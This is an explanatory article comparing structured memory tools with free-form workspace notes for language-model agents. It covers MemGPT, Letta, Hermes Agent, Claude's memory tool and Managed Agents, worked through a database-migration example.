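# Structured memory tools and free-form workspace notes for language-model agents

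## What memory means for a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, such as opening a file or running a command, and using each result to choose the next step. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. For such an agent, memory is information stored outside the model that can be returned to it later. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an external repository that bridges the model's frozen knowledge and a changing environment. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include the model's weights and internal states as well as external text records and search indices. Memory tools and notes files both store text outside the model. People who build agents disagree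 about how structured that text should be, which tools should access it, and whether the agent or the software around it should save and retrieve it.

### Why an agent forgets

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anthropic's lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* uses the term "parametric memory" for whatever a model can recite from training. This memory covers a great deal of public information but nothing in a private database that a company set up last month.

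Everything else has to be in the context window, the text a model can draw on while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, but the comparison is imperfect because the model keeps nothing between calls. The harness is the software that builds the prompt, calls the model, runs the tools the model requests, and starts and ends the work. It makes separate calls look like a continuing conversation by resending the whole transcript at every step, with the new text added.

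Luo and colleagues put a single step into a formula:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

The next action $a_t$ depends on the weights $\theta$, the standing instructions $I$, the latest observation $o_t$, and $m_t$, the part of the memory store $M$ retrieved at that step. The weights have no time index because they stay fixed while the agent runs. The store affects the action only through $m_t$, so a stored fact has no effect on a step unless it is retrieved then.

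Flagship Claude models take up to a million tokens (word fragments), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, but even a window that large may not be enough to replace a memory store. The window also holds the files an agent opens and the logs it prints, and models work less well as it fills. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", a decline in how accurately models recall information as the number of tokens in the window grows. This happens partly because every token attends to every other, so $n$ tokens make $n^2$ pairs. Models have also seen far fewer long sequences than short ones in training. The decline is gradual and is milder in some models than in others.

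Long projects therefore run as a series of sessions, each of them one run of the agent that begins with a fresh context. Anthropic's engineers, in a post that VentureBeat quotes, wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." (Usage varies. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, about a hosted service for long-running agents, gives the name "session" to the append-only log of everything that happened, which is closer to what one would call a verbatim record: the original conversation, unaltered.)

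Suppose an agent has to migrate a company's database over ten sessions. In session 1 it connects on port 5432 and copies the first tables. At the start of session 2 the connection fails. The agent checks the password, then the firewall, and finally finds a line in an operations log showing that the service has moved to port 6432. It reconnects and continues copying. Session 3 will start with the same weights and an empty transcript, so unless something carries the new port over, the agent will try 5432 and repeat the whole search.

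The port can get lost even before session 2 is over. When a conversation nears the limit of the window, the harness compacts it. The harness holds back the next message, asks the model to summarize the conversation, replaces the history with the summary, and then lets the work continue. In Claude Code, the model keeps architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, drops redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. Anthropic acknowledges that compaction that cuts too much can drop a detail whose importance shows only later. For example, a reasonable summary of session 2 might read "fixed the connection problem; customer table copied, orders half done" and omit the port.

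A summary may also preserve a mistaken conclusion after the evidence behind it has left the context, as *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), points out. For example, if the agent first blamed an expired password, the summary could present that as settled. The agent can still recover the evidence and correct the error if the harness keeps the verbatim record. Anthropic's hosted service keeps the log outside the context window, and the model can retrieve parts of it, such as the events just before a particular moment.

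### One fact, from discovery to correction

Unlike compaction, which keeps a single session going, memory has to carry a fact from one session to the next. The port number can be lost at several points in that process.

The agent first has to notice that the port number is worth keeping. In the transcript of session 2, it looks much like the password and firewall checks, which nobody will need again. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves a fact if it would be useful in a future conversation and leaves out whatever the model can derive from the codebase. By that rule, the agent should save the port if it came from an operations log, but probably not if it is in a settings file in the repository, where the agent can look up the current value.

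Then somebody, or something, has to write it down. In a structured memory tool, a dedicated tool that stores memory as named entries with defined, size-limited fields, the port might look like this:

```
name:         database-port
description:  Port on which the database accepts connections
value:        6432 since session 2; 5432 no longer works
limit:        200 characters
```

The fields follow Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, the documentation of an agent platform that grew out of the MemGPT research system, except that Letta's word for the name is "label". Among workspace notes, which are files of any name and layout that the agent writes with its general file tools, the same fact is one line among others:

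```
- customer table copied, row counts match (session 1)
- DB MOVED: port 6432, not 5432 (ops log, session 2)
- orders table times out unless copied in batches
```

A program can read, replace or delete the entry by name, and its size is bounded by the field limit, the largest size that the tool allows for one field. The line has no name or size limit of its own. The agent gets at it by opening or searching the file, where a reader can see from the surrounding lines what else was going on.

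The text must also outlast the session and be stored where the next session can read it. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps its memory files. Those files stay on one machine, though, so if session 3 runs in the cloud, it can't read the note from session 2. According to *Using agent memory*, any state an agent has built up in Anthropic's hosted service is lost when the session ends, unless the developer has attached a memory store.

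How session 3 finds the fact depends on how the memory is loaded. Always-loaded memory is in the prompt at every step, so the agent doesn't have to look for it, but it adds tokens to every step. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the manual page for Hermes Agent, describes a small version with two files of at most 2,200 and 1,375 characters, or about 800 and 500 tokens. At 1,300 tokens a step, a 200-step session sends the model 260,000 tokens of memory, most of it irrelevant to most steps. Caching can lower the price of repeated text, but the text still takes up room in the context window. On-demand memory stays on disk and takes up no room until the agent opens it, but the agent must suspect that there is something to read. An agent that sees 5432 in an old script has no particular reason to suspect that.

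Many systems do some of each. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, and leaves the detailed notes in separate files for the agent to open. If the pointer to the port is on line 240 of the index, session 3 starts without it.

An agent can open the right file and still miss the fact it needs. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude's memory tool truncates its view of any text file longer than 16,000 characters, and the model has to request a further range to see the rest. An agent may also read a fact and not use it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code treats its memory as context, not as enforced configuration, and that the model may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. If session 1 left a note with the old port and session 2 added a line with the new one without removing the old, both would be in the prompt,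 and the agent might follow either.

The last stage, correction, may be the hardest. Luo and colleagues observe that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign, because its meaning is still relevant. A note about port 5432 still closely matches the question of how to connect to the database, even after the port changes. Builders have tried several remedies. Writing a new value to one of Letta's blocks replaces all of its content, which removes the stale port along with anything else the block held. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, the editor's agent can downvote an outdated memory and store a corrected replacement. GitHub (2026) has its Copilot agents store each memory with citations to the code that supports it, so that an agent can check that code before relying on the memory. This suits facts recorded in code, but a fact from an operations log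 would need some other check, such as trying the connection.

### Form, tools and initiative

The contrast between a structured memory tool and free-form notes bundles together three choices that a designer can make separately.

An agent's memory can be stored as bounded entries or as arbitrary files, and the agent can access it through a dedicated memory tool or through the general file tools it already uses for its work. A dedicated tool can manage arbitrary files. Claude's memory tool, for example, has six commands (view, create, replace text, insert, delete, rename) for managing a directory of files with any names and contents. Hermes Agent also edits its memory through a memory tool, but its plain files have hard character limits.

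Initiative concerns who decides to save or load a memory. With deliberate memory, the agent decides when to save or read. With automatic memory, the harness saves memories or puts them into the prompt without the agent deciding. A system can combine the two, for example by letting the agent choose what to write but not what the next session sees. OpenAI's Codex goes furthest toward automatic memory. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, when the feature is on, the harness turns earlier conversations into local memory files in the background and injects them into later sessions. It waits until a conversation has been idle for a while to avoid summarizing unfinished work. In the migration example, a session 3 that began minutes after session 2 might therefore start before the harness had written the port to the files.

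| System | Form of storage | Tools for memory | Who saves | Who loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | Two files with character limits | Dedicated tool | Agent | Harness, at session start |
| Copilot agents in VS Code | Separate facts and preferences | Dedicated tool | Agent | Agent, at session start |
| Claude's memory tool | Arbitrary files | Dedicated tool | Agent | Agent, under a standing instruction to look first |
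| Claude Code's auto memory | Size-limited index, plus topic files | General file tools | Agent | Harness for the index, agent for the rest |
| Memory stores in Anthropic's hosted service | Text documents in a directory | General file tools | Agent | Agent, from a description that the harness puts in the prompt |
| Codex memories | Files that the harness generates | None needed | Harness | Harness |

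An experiment that swapped Hermes Agent's memory for Claude Code's would change the form of storage, the tools and part of the loading at once, so it would be unclear which change caused any difference in the results.

Advocates of structured memory tools want the agent to use a dedicated tool to store what it learns as named entries with field limits. The port would be one entry, and the agent would overwrite it whenever the port changed.

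Advocates of workspace notes want the agent to write ordinary files with its general file tools and organize them as the work requires. The agent would write the port as a line in whichever file it expected to check before connecting.

On the third view, the harness should save and supply the information without waiting for the agent to choose. It would take the port from the record of session 2 and put it into the prompt of session 3.

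## The case for memory tools with named, bounded entries

The argument for structured memory tools began with the small size of context windows. In 2023, GPT-4 had a context window of 8,192 tokens, enough for about 140 short chat messages. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the model should manage this space itself by calling functions that move text into and out of the prompt. Several companies have since built tools with the same main parts: a small store that stays in the prompt, a limit on its size, and a dedicated function for changing it.

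### MemGPT's two tiers

Operating systems give programs the illusion of more memory than a machine has by moving data between fast memory and disk. MemGPT does the same, treating the prompt as fast memory. Besides instructions and a queue of recent messages, the prompt contains a fixed-size block of text called the working context, which the model can change only through function calls. In a chat agent, this block holds key facts about the user and the agent's persona. It was later renamed core memory, and Letta's *Base tools* lists two functions for editing it, `core_memory_append` and `core_memory_replace`, that newer tools have superseded.

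Two databases sit outside the prompt. Recall storage keeps every message, and archival storage holds texts of any length. The agent searches both by function call and gets the results one page at a time, so a search can't overflow the context window.

When the prompt fills, say, 70% of the window, the software inserts a warning, and the agent can use the remaining room to save what matters. In the migration example, the agent would write port 6432 into the working context at this point. At 100%, the software replaces perhaps half of the queued messages with a summary. The message about the port is then gone from the prompt, but the number is still in the working context and the message is still in recall storage. If the agent tries to add text to a full working context, the function fails, and the next model call includes the error.

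Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about earlier chats. Each chat had five sessions of roughly a dozen messages, and each question had a narrow answer that depended on the chat. GPT-4 alone answered 32.1% correctly, and GPT-4 with MemGPT answered 92.5%. This gap is weak evidence for bounded entries. The baseline had only a lossy summary of the sessions, whereas MemGPT could search their full text, so much of the gain may come from access to the verbatim record. By the paper's estimate of message length, all sixty or so messages would also have fit in GPT-4's context window.

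Another of their tests is more relevant to the working context. The agent wrote an opening message for a new session, and the researchers measured how closely it matched a list of facts summarizing the earlier sessions. MemGPT with GPT-4 scored 0.868, against 0.800 for an opener written by a person. Packer and colleagues say storage in the working context was key to this result, but they published no scores for MemGPT without that storage.

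### Letta's memory blocks, field by field

According to Letta, the chat agent in MemGPT had two blocks, "human" for facts about the user and "persona" for the agent's own character. If the agent said it liked vanilla ice cream, it could write this into the persona block and give the same answer the next time somebody asked. Letta, which has since moved toward files, generalized this design so that developers can attach any number of blocks to an agent, all with the same fields.

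The label is the block's unique name. The editing tools take it as an argument, so the agent has to state which block it means to change. The description explains what belongs in the block, and Letta calls it the main information an agent uses to decide how to read and write there. Letta supplies default descriptions for "human" and "persona", but a block called "database" has only the description its developer writes, such as "current connection details for the database being migrated".

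A block's value is a plain string, so it can also hold a list or dictionary as text. Letta's *Creating custom memory classes* stores a task queue this way. The limit is 5,000 characters in most of Letta's examples and 2,000 for the task queue. A read-only flag keeps a block in view but stops the agent from changing it, which suits company policies and other text that several agents share.

Every block stays in the prompt at every step. The platform displays them one after another, each with its description and a count of the characters used. The agent can insert text at a given line, replace an exact string, or rewrite the whole value. The replacement tool returns an error if the string occurs more than once in the block, which keeps the agent from changing the wrong line.

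A block usually holds much more than a single fact. A tool can find the "database" block by name, but the lines inside it are free text, which the software can't interpret any better than the lines in a notes file.

### Smaller limits and typed notes

Nous Research's Hermes Agent has much tighter limits, which apply to each of its two files as a whole. Nous Research expects the 2,200-character notes file to hold 8 to 15 entries, or roughly 150 to 275 characters each. The entries have no names, so the agent identifies the one it wants to change by quoting text found only in that entry. The tool can add, patch and remove entries, but it has no read command because the harness puts both files into the prompt.

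Cloudflare's *Conversation state and memory*, from the documentation for its agent-building kit, describes a design closer to Letta's. Each writable block has a name, a description and a limit in tokens, such as 1,100 for learned facts and 2,000 for a task list. The prompt shows how full each block is. For collections too big for the prompt, a block can show only the number of indexed entries, and the agent can search them.

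Both systems freeze the memory text in the prompt so that the model provider can reuse its cached processing. In Hermes Agent, a fact saved during a session goes to disk at once but appears in the prompt only at the start of the next session. Cloudflare lets developers refresh the prompt between turns.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, applies the idea to agents that operate desktop software and websites. Such an agent may read a total in a spreadsheet and need it a hundred clicks later in an email. It can save the total with a note tool, which takes a text of up to 8,000 characters, a reason of up to 2,000, and a type. Notes of the types fact, constraint and decision hold knowledge and choices that the agent expects to reuse. Corrections and precautions record lessons and risks, and checkpoints record progress and unfinished work.

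A newer note can replace an outdated one, and the memory service adds the notes that are still active to each prompt, up to a set budget. The tool's arguments don't identify the note to replace, so the service presumably finds it. The notes protect a fact from compaction, but they belong to one task and session, so they don't carry the fact into a later session as the migration agent would need.

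In one recorded task, the agent had to match invoices to bank payments and send photographs to two clients. One client had paid an $800 invoice in full and was due the whole gallery. The other had paid $250 of $500 and was due only a watermarked preview with a reminder of the balance. The agent noted the unpaid $250 and the preview-only rule at its 46th decision. Almost 190 decisions later, long after the bank records had left its recent context, it sent the right message, and the task received full credit. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* credits notes and compaction together, so the case doesn't show whether the agent needed the note.

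The main results don't measure the effect of the tool by itself. NorthCUA-Pro, the largest model, scores 88.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop work, but that score reflects the whole system. The team also compared its models before and after each stage of training, using the same tools each time, so those gains don't measure the effect of the notes either.

| System | Stored unit | How the agent picks one to change | Limit |
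|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | Labeled block | By label | Characters per block, set by the developer |
| Cloudflare | Named block | By name | Tokens per block, set by the developer |
| Nous Research's Hermes Agent | Unnamed entry in one of two files | By quoting a unique piece of its text | 2,200 or 1,375 characters for the whole file |
| *NorthCUA Technical Report* | Typed note | By writing a replacement | 8,000 characters per note, plus a budget for what the prompt shows |

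### Why separate entries might be more reliable

Advocates base their case mostly on how the tools work. Letta writes that managing context carefully can "dramatically improve" an agent's performance and that distinct blocks make its behavior more predictable, but gives no figures for either claim. Its only practical example is a research agent built by the company 11x. Letta reports that the agent benefited from tracking its progress in a block.

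A dedicated tool lets people check whether the agent saved something, because each save appears in the transcript as a call containing the new text. The most common complaint about Hermes Agent's memory is that the agent promises to remember something, such as a folder's location, but starts the next session without it. In the large majority of these cases, according to Nous Research, the agent never called the memory tool. Models with fewer than about 30 billion parameters often make this mistake. A user can find out whether the information was saved by opening the memory file, and a harness could in principle flag any promise to remember that came without a memory call.

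The complaint also counts against the position, since having a dedicated tool did not make those models use it. Packer and colleagues had a similar problem in 2023, when MemGPT did much worse on document questions with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, and they blamed the weaker model's function calling. Edits to a notes file are tool calls too, so they also leave a trace. But a program can recognize a memory call as an attempt to remember something and can refuse it, as Hermes Agent's tool does with exact duplicates.

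Names and descriptions also give the agent an index. If an agent's memory has twelve entries, each with a label and description totaling 150 characters, the index takes up about 450 tokens, and the agent can use it to decide which entry to open. Letta's blocks are always in the prompt, so there the index helps mainly with writing. An agent that has just learned the database's new port can see that a "database" entry exists and correct it. In a long file, it might add a line at the bottom and leave the old port higher up. This is plausible reasoning, not a measured result.

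The closest thing to a test of lookup by name is an experiment in MemGPT. Packer and colleagues gave the models 140 pairs of random identifiers, in which the value of one pair could be the key to another, and asked for the value at the end of the chain. GPT-4 alone got no answers right once the chain had three links beyond the first pair. GPT-4 with MemGPT looked up one key at a time, and longer chains did not reduce its accuracy. But the question contained the exact starting key, which an agent whose connection has just failed does not have. That agent has to suspect that an entry about the port exists, and the entry's label and description are the only things in the prompt that could lead it to.

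Another advantage is that the agent can get an error as soon as it tries to write, as in Hermes Agent. If the notes file holds 2,100 of its 2,200 characters and the agent tries to add 250, the tool rejects the addition. Nous Research's sample error message contains the size of the excess, 153 characters (the extra three are presumably the separator between entries), the current entries, and an instruction to free the space and add the new entry in one batch of changes. The tool checks the limit only against the result of the whole batch, so the agent doesn't have to delete anything before it knows that the addition will succeed.

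An index file, by contrast, can grow past the portion that a harness loads even though every write succeeds, as with the pointer on line 240 in Claude Code. The failure then appears in session 3 as a missing fact, whereas the memory tool returns an error in session 2, while the agent still has the operations log open and can judge what to shorten. No experiment in these sources tests whether agents shorten the right things when they get such an error, so this argument too rests on reasoning.

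Advocates also say that an agent can change one entry without rewriting the rest, though this has worked less well in practice. Hermes Agent once had a `replace` action that overwrote the whole matching entry. Models used it as if it swapped one phrase for another, erasing the other facts in the entry. Nous Research replaced it with a `patch` action that changes only the quoted words.

The limits probably made this worse. A tight limit encourages agents to pack several facts into each entry, as Nous Research recommends, but an agent cannot safely overwrite an entry that holds five facts. Separate entries provide the promised isolation only if each holds one fact, or if the tool can edit part of an entry, as an ordinary text editor does. Sharing entries causes a similar problem. When two agents set the value of the same Letta block at once, the later write replaces the earlier one.

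Finally, a dedicated store keeps memory apart from the agent's working files. The migration agent's notes won't turn up in a commit, and a cleanup of the project directory won't delete them. The case is strongest for agents that work by mouse and keyboard, which would otherwise have to open an editor, type, save and return to the original window just to record a number. NorthCUA's note tool needs no action on the screen and adds no screenshot to the context. A coding agent gains much less because it already edits files with one call. A separate store also means that colleagues who read the repository won't see what the agent has learned.

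### The arithmetic of field limits

Suppose that the migration agent has twelve entries, each with a limit of 2,000 characters, the figure in Letta's task-queue example. At four characters a token, the most that these entries can add to any step is

$$\frac{12 \times 2{,}000}{4} = 6{,}000 \text{ tokens.}$$

Sending up to 6,000 tokens of memory at every step adds up to as many as 1.2 million tokens over a 200-step session. Those 6,000 tokens would have filled 73% of the 2023 GPT-4's window, but they fill only 0.6% of a million-token window. The original argument for limiting memory, that the window had little room, therefore mostly no longer applies to models with the largest windows. However, sending the text at every step still costs money, and accuracy still falls as irrelevant text builds up in the window.

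The token ceiling is only an estimate, because the limit is set in characters. Four characters a token is a rule of thumb for ordinary English, but memory entries are full of paths, addresses and version numbers, which break into more tokens. Nous Research's figures for Hermes Agent work out at 2.75 characters a token, and at that rate the twelve entries could reach about 8,700 tokens. Limits set in tokens, as in Cloudflare's kit, avoid the conversion.

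A limit on each entry doesn't cap the total size of memory if the agent can keep adding entries. A sample tool published by Letta creates a new block whenever the agent names one that doesn't exist, and each new entry of 2,000 characters can add another 500 tokens to every step. Hermes Agent avoids this problem by applying its limits to a whole file rather than to each entry.

Suppose the entry on migration progress holds 1,900 characters and the agent tries to add a 300-character note. The total would exceed the 2,000-character limit by 200, so the tool rejects the write. The agent can condense the entry, perhaps by replacing session 1's row counts for every table with "customer tables copied, counts match". Or it can move the connection details into a new entry. This preserves every word, but a thirteenth entry raises the memory's maximum size to 6,500 tokens. In Hermes Agent, splitting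 would not free any space, since both entries would count toward the same 2,200-character limit.

Advocates regard this friction as useful. Without a limit, adding a line is always easier than deciding which old line to drop, so the memory fills with things nobody needs. Nous Research advises agents to merge entries once a file is more than 80% full, and its examples show the kind of text the limit should produce. A good entry gives the staging server's address, its port (2222, not 22), and the location of the key. A bad one begins with the date and recounts how the agent explored the project.

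Some evidence suggests that a small memory need not hurt performance. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) varied the memory budget of simulated social agents from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens and found no significant effect on goal completion, social recall or its other measures. The rule for choosing what to forget mattered more. The proposed explanation is that retrieval passed only a limited part of the store to the model, so a bigger store mostly added text that the model never received. This supports the advocates' view that selection matters more than capacity. The result is weaker evidence for limits as tight as Hermes Agent's 1,300 tokens, which is below the tested range, or for tasks that cannot continue without one specific detail, such as a port number.

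### Lost detail and ill-fitting forms

One objection to limits is that the agent must decide what to discard before it knows what it will need. Row counts that seem no longer needed in session 2 may be the only clue in session 7, when a table turns out to be short. *Custom Memory Block Size Update Tool*, a post on Letta's forum, describes one user's workaround, a tool that raises a block's limit whenever an insertion fails for lack of room. The insertion then succeeds, but the limit no longer forces the agent to choose what to keep or caps how much context the block uses.

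The better answer, already present in MemGPT, is to use the bounded store only as the upper tier and keep the full record searchable. Hermes Agent keeps all its past sessions in a database, and its `session_search` tool returns the original messages without summarizing them. The agent could still find the row counts from session 1 if it searched for them. This makes the loss recoverable, but the agent then relies for much of its memory on a verbatim record that has neither field limits nor curated entries.

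A different problem with fixed forms is that the work may not fit them. "The orders table times out unless copied in batches" could be a fact, a constraint or a precaution. NorthCUA's tool accepts "plan" and "other" as types too, but files both under checkpoints, so an observation that fits nowhere ends up labeled as progress. Letta's design largely avoids this problem because it fixes only the fields around the text and leaves the value free-form. An agent can keep a table, a checklist or a paragraph in a block, up to the limit. But it can't easily expand the layout as the project grows, for example by keeping a long history in one place and a diagram in another.

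Agents can also learn to fill in a structured memory when it doesn't help. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small vision-language model, to use a structured memory called ATMem while operating graphical interfaces. After training on demonstrations, the model used the memory even on tasks where it brought no benefit. Rewarding the model for finishing tasks didn't stop this, because such a reward doesn't distinguish memory that helped from memory that merely did no harm. The researchers then ran each task with and without the memory and trained the model on the difference, which removed unnecessary memory calls while preserving useful ones. The problem came more from the training than from the structure, but the experiment shows that frequent, well-formed entries don't prove that a memory is useful.

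Keeping the entries in the prompt at every step doesn't guarantee that the agent uses them. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) added a second agent that maintained a memory bank for the working agent, and tested the pair on $\tau^2$-Bench. In one version, the working agent had the whole bank in its prompt at every step. In the full version, the memory agent decided at each point whether to send a short reminder. Showing the whole bank was competitive, but its gains were less even across the benchmark's three domains, and the selective reminders had the highest average. The result counts against assuming that an agent will use a fact because it is in the prompt, but not against storing facts in bounded entries.

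*MemOS* (2025) argues that tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting entries are only a patch, because a lasting memory also needs version management, access control and rules for how it changes over time. It proposes a rival system that supplies them. The criticism is partly fair. Letta's read-only flag is a simple form of access control, but the documented fields of a block include no history. If the agent overwrites the correct port with a wrong one, the entry keeps no trace of the old value, and the next session has to recover it from the conversation log or by trying the connection again.

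## The case for ordinary notes in the workspace

A coding agent spends most of its time searching, reading and editing files, so advocates of workspace notes see no reason to give it separate memory tools. The notes are usually Markdown files (plain text with light formatting), which a person can also open and correct. In 2026 Anthropic and Letta, which had both built dedicated memory functions, moved to designs of this kind.

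### Familiar tools and a layout that can change

In *Agent memory as a file format*, the software developer Cal Paterson argues for "more model, less mechanism". An interface with many functions fills the prompt with their descriptions, and one with few functions limits the agent to what its designer foresaw. File tools avoid this trade-off because a coding agent already has them and can combine them freely. Paterson has seen agents use Perl to find and replace text across all their notes, and use SQLite, a database program, to query small tables they had put inside notes. If the migration agent's server got a new name, one command could correct forty notes, while a memory tool that replaces one exact string at a time would need forty edits.

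Paterson also expects notes to improve as models do, because a better model will write better pages and think of new ways to search them, while a fixed set of functions would limit what it could do. Paterson bases this prediction on personal experience and gives no measurements to support it.

Files also let the agent change how its notes are organized. The migration might begin with one list of tables, and by session 6 it might need a page on time-outs, a table of batch sizes and a rollback plan. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, argue that predefined records and fixed rules can't easily accommodate such changes. Their system, SOMEM, keeps memory in linked documents that the agent organizes itself. The software validates each update and derives extra views of the documents, sorted by time, relation and recency. To answer a question, the agent chooses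 what to search, follows links and opens the original evidence when it needs to. Other models could use a memory that one model had built, which suggests that the layouts didn't rely on conventions only that model could follow.

Agents seem able to choose a structure for their memory when told to. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that call for organizing knowledge, for example as a to-do list, a graph or a running total. Agents explicitly told to organize their memory reliably solved problems of a size at which agents that only retrieved passages struggled. This result favors organizing over mere retrieval, but it doesn't favor files over bounded entries, because a running total would fit in a Letta block just as well. Some agents also built the wrong structure for the task.

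### Prose pages and project documents

Paterson also objects to "distilled facts". A short fact can be correct but leave out the condition that makes it useful. Suppose the migration agent stores "orders table: batches of 500". A paragraph could add that larger batches timed out only while the nightly backup was running, so an agent that read it in session 8 could use larger batches during the day.

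Paterson's remedy is a folder of Markdown pages, each with an optional header for a title, dates and a one-line summary. An optional index allows semantic search, which finds text with a similar meaning even when the words differ. Each page should be short enough for the indexing model to process whole, which sets a soft limit of about 8,000 characters, or 1,300 words. Paterson thinks this would make sense anyway. Even with the limit, one page can hold more than three times as much as Hermes Agent's entire notes file.

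Paterson prefers search to following links. An agent that needs a page four links below the front page makes five calls. At two or three seconds each, they take 10 to 15 seconds. With search it makes two calls, one to find the relevant pages and one to read them all in parallel. An agent following links also has to judge pages by their titles, so it would probably skip a page called "Orders table" that mentions the new port in passing. Search by content might find that page, though an index with only one record per page may represent a passing remark poorly.

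Liao (2026), in *Agents Don't Need Memory. They Need Documentation*, attacks a different target: plugins that cut old conversations into snippets, store them in a search index and attach the five most similar ones to every prompt. Kevin Liao, a developer, lists five faults:

- Similarity doesn't show whether a snippet is correct or current.
- A snippet loses the motives and circumstances around it.
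- The plugin treats the past as true although the code changes daily.
- An agent can't search for something it doesn't know exists.
- Nobody can audit thousands of snippets in a database.

Liao proposes that the agent write specifications, decisions, research and instructions as project documents. The agent would consult them before each task and update them afterwards, while it still had the full context.

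Only the loss of context clearly counts against structured memory tools. A person can read through twelve named entries, and the agent doesn't need to search them if they are always loaded. Documents can also go stale, and an agent may not realize that one exists. Liao addresses both problems with a routine of consulting and updating the documents, which works only if the agent follows it.

Liao and Paterson disagree about similarity search. A search would still return the outdated note about port 5432, which supports Liao's position. Each has built the kind of tool they recommend. Liao cites over a year of personal use and Paterson cites personal observations, but neither offers a comparison.

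Coding agents already write documentation often. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 316 sessions in which agents touched documentation, and in 184 of them the agent both read and wrote some. Of 33,097 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) by agents, 41.5% changed documentation. Where the order of the changes was visible, documentation came first in only 10% of cases, so agents mostly write it alongside the code or afterwards, as Liao advises. These figures don't measure whether later sessions benefited.

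Some of those changes were to instruction files that agents read when they start work. AGENTS.md, the most common, changed in 692 pull requests. A colleague who reviews such a pull request can see what the agent wrote for later agents and correct it before they read it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives a similar reason for storing an agent's memory as Markdown files, predicting that "inspectable, editable" memory will remain valuable even as context windows grow.

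### Claude's memory tool as a middle case

Claude's memory tool gives the agent dedicated commands, similar to a text editor's, but lets it store arbitrary files under one directory, `/memories`.

| Command | Effect | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| `view` | Lists a directory two levels deep with file sizes, or shows a file with line numbers | The path doesn't exist |
| `create` | Writes a new file | The file already exists (a developer may allow overwriting instead) |
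| `str_replace` | Swaps one exact string for another, or deletes it | The string is missing or occurs more than once |
| `insert` | Adds text after a given line | The line number is out of range |
| `delete` | Removes a file, or a directory with everything in it | The path is `/memories` itself |
| `rename` | Renames or moves a file or directory | The destination already exists |

The commands take no description, type or size limit, but their error messages can help the agent keep its notes correct. If the agent tries to replace "5432" with "6432" in a file that contains the old port twice, the recommended error message gives the line numbers of both occurrences, so the agent learns about the second outdated copy.

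Claude only requests these operations, and the developer's application carries them out, so the "directory" can be a set of records in a database. The application also has to supply any limits. Anthropic advises developers to cap file sizes, delete files that nobody has opened for a long time and strip out sensitive data before saving. For software projects, it recommends that the first session deliberately set up the memory files, with a progress log, a checklist of features and a reference to any startup script. The agent is free to choose a layout, but Anthropic evidently doesn't expect it to find the best one without guidance.

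When Anthropic announced the memory tool in 2025, it reported a 39% improvement on an internal test of agentic search. That gain came from using the tool with context editing, which clears old tool results from the prompt, so it is weak evidence for the tool alone and no evidence on whether files or entries work better.

### The change of interface in Managed Agents

Anthropic went further with Managed Agents, its hosted service launched on April 8, 2026. Memory began as a research preview with six dedicated functions. *使用记忆* ("Using memory"), Anthropic's Chinese-language guide from that stage, lists them as `memory_list`, `memory_search`, `memory_read`, `memory_write`, `memory_edit` and `memory_delete`. Each memory could hold up to 100 KB, about 25,000 tokens, and Anthropic advised developers to use many small files instead of a few large ones.

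According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), memory entered public beta on April 23. By then, a directory had replaced the six functions. Each memory store now appears as a folder under `/mnt/memory/`, and the agent works on it with the same file tools it uses for everything else. To find the port, the agent can now search the folder with `grep`, the standard text-search command, and combine that with any other command, instead of calling `memory_search` and then `memory_read`.

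Anthropic replaced the tools but hardly changed the form of storage. Before and after April 23, a store was a collection of text documents at paths such as `/preferences/formatting.md`. One drawback is that a monitoring program can no longer recognize a save by the function's name. Saves now appear in the log as ordinary file operations, so the program has to check which path the agent wrote to.

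Anthropic writes in *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* that agents use memory best "when it builds on the tools they already use". It says that with files, its latest models save more comprehensive and better organized memories and choose more carefully what to keep. Anthropic refers to internal benchmarks but published no scores from them. In a talk a few weeks later, an Anthropic product manager called the company's earlier forms of memory "pretty constrained" and described the change as part of a general effort to leave more decisions to the model. The manager said Claude Opus 4.7 was much better at choosing a file structure. The argument therefore depends on a strong model and may not apply to the small models that often fail even to call Hermes Agent's memory tool.

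The announcement also includes figures from customers. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, reported 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency. A transcript of the product manager's talk gives the drop in errors as 90%, apparently also for Rakuten. Wisedocs reported that it verified documents 30% faster. Neither company describes a control group, so other changes made at the same time could account for part of the gains. Even if memory caused all of them, the figures don't separate the effect of storing memory as files from the effect of having any memory at all.

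### Letta's context repositories

Letta's founders wrote the MemGPT paper, but in 2026 Letta moved from memory blocks to context repositories, which store an agent's memory as Markdown files in Git. When a user switched an existing agent over, the software detached the agent's `memory` tool and copied its memory blocks into files. Letta then announced that it would remove older functions such as `core_memory_replace`, explaining that it had designed many of its features before agents routinely had a computer to work on.

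Much of the old block survived the move.

| Part of a block | In a context repository |
|---|---|
| Label | The path of the file |
| Description | A line in the file's header, still required |
| Value | The Markdown text below the header |
| Limit | At first required, later optional, and now undocumented |
| Read-only flag | A header field that the agent cannot change |
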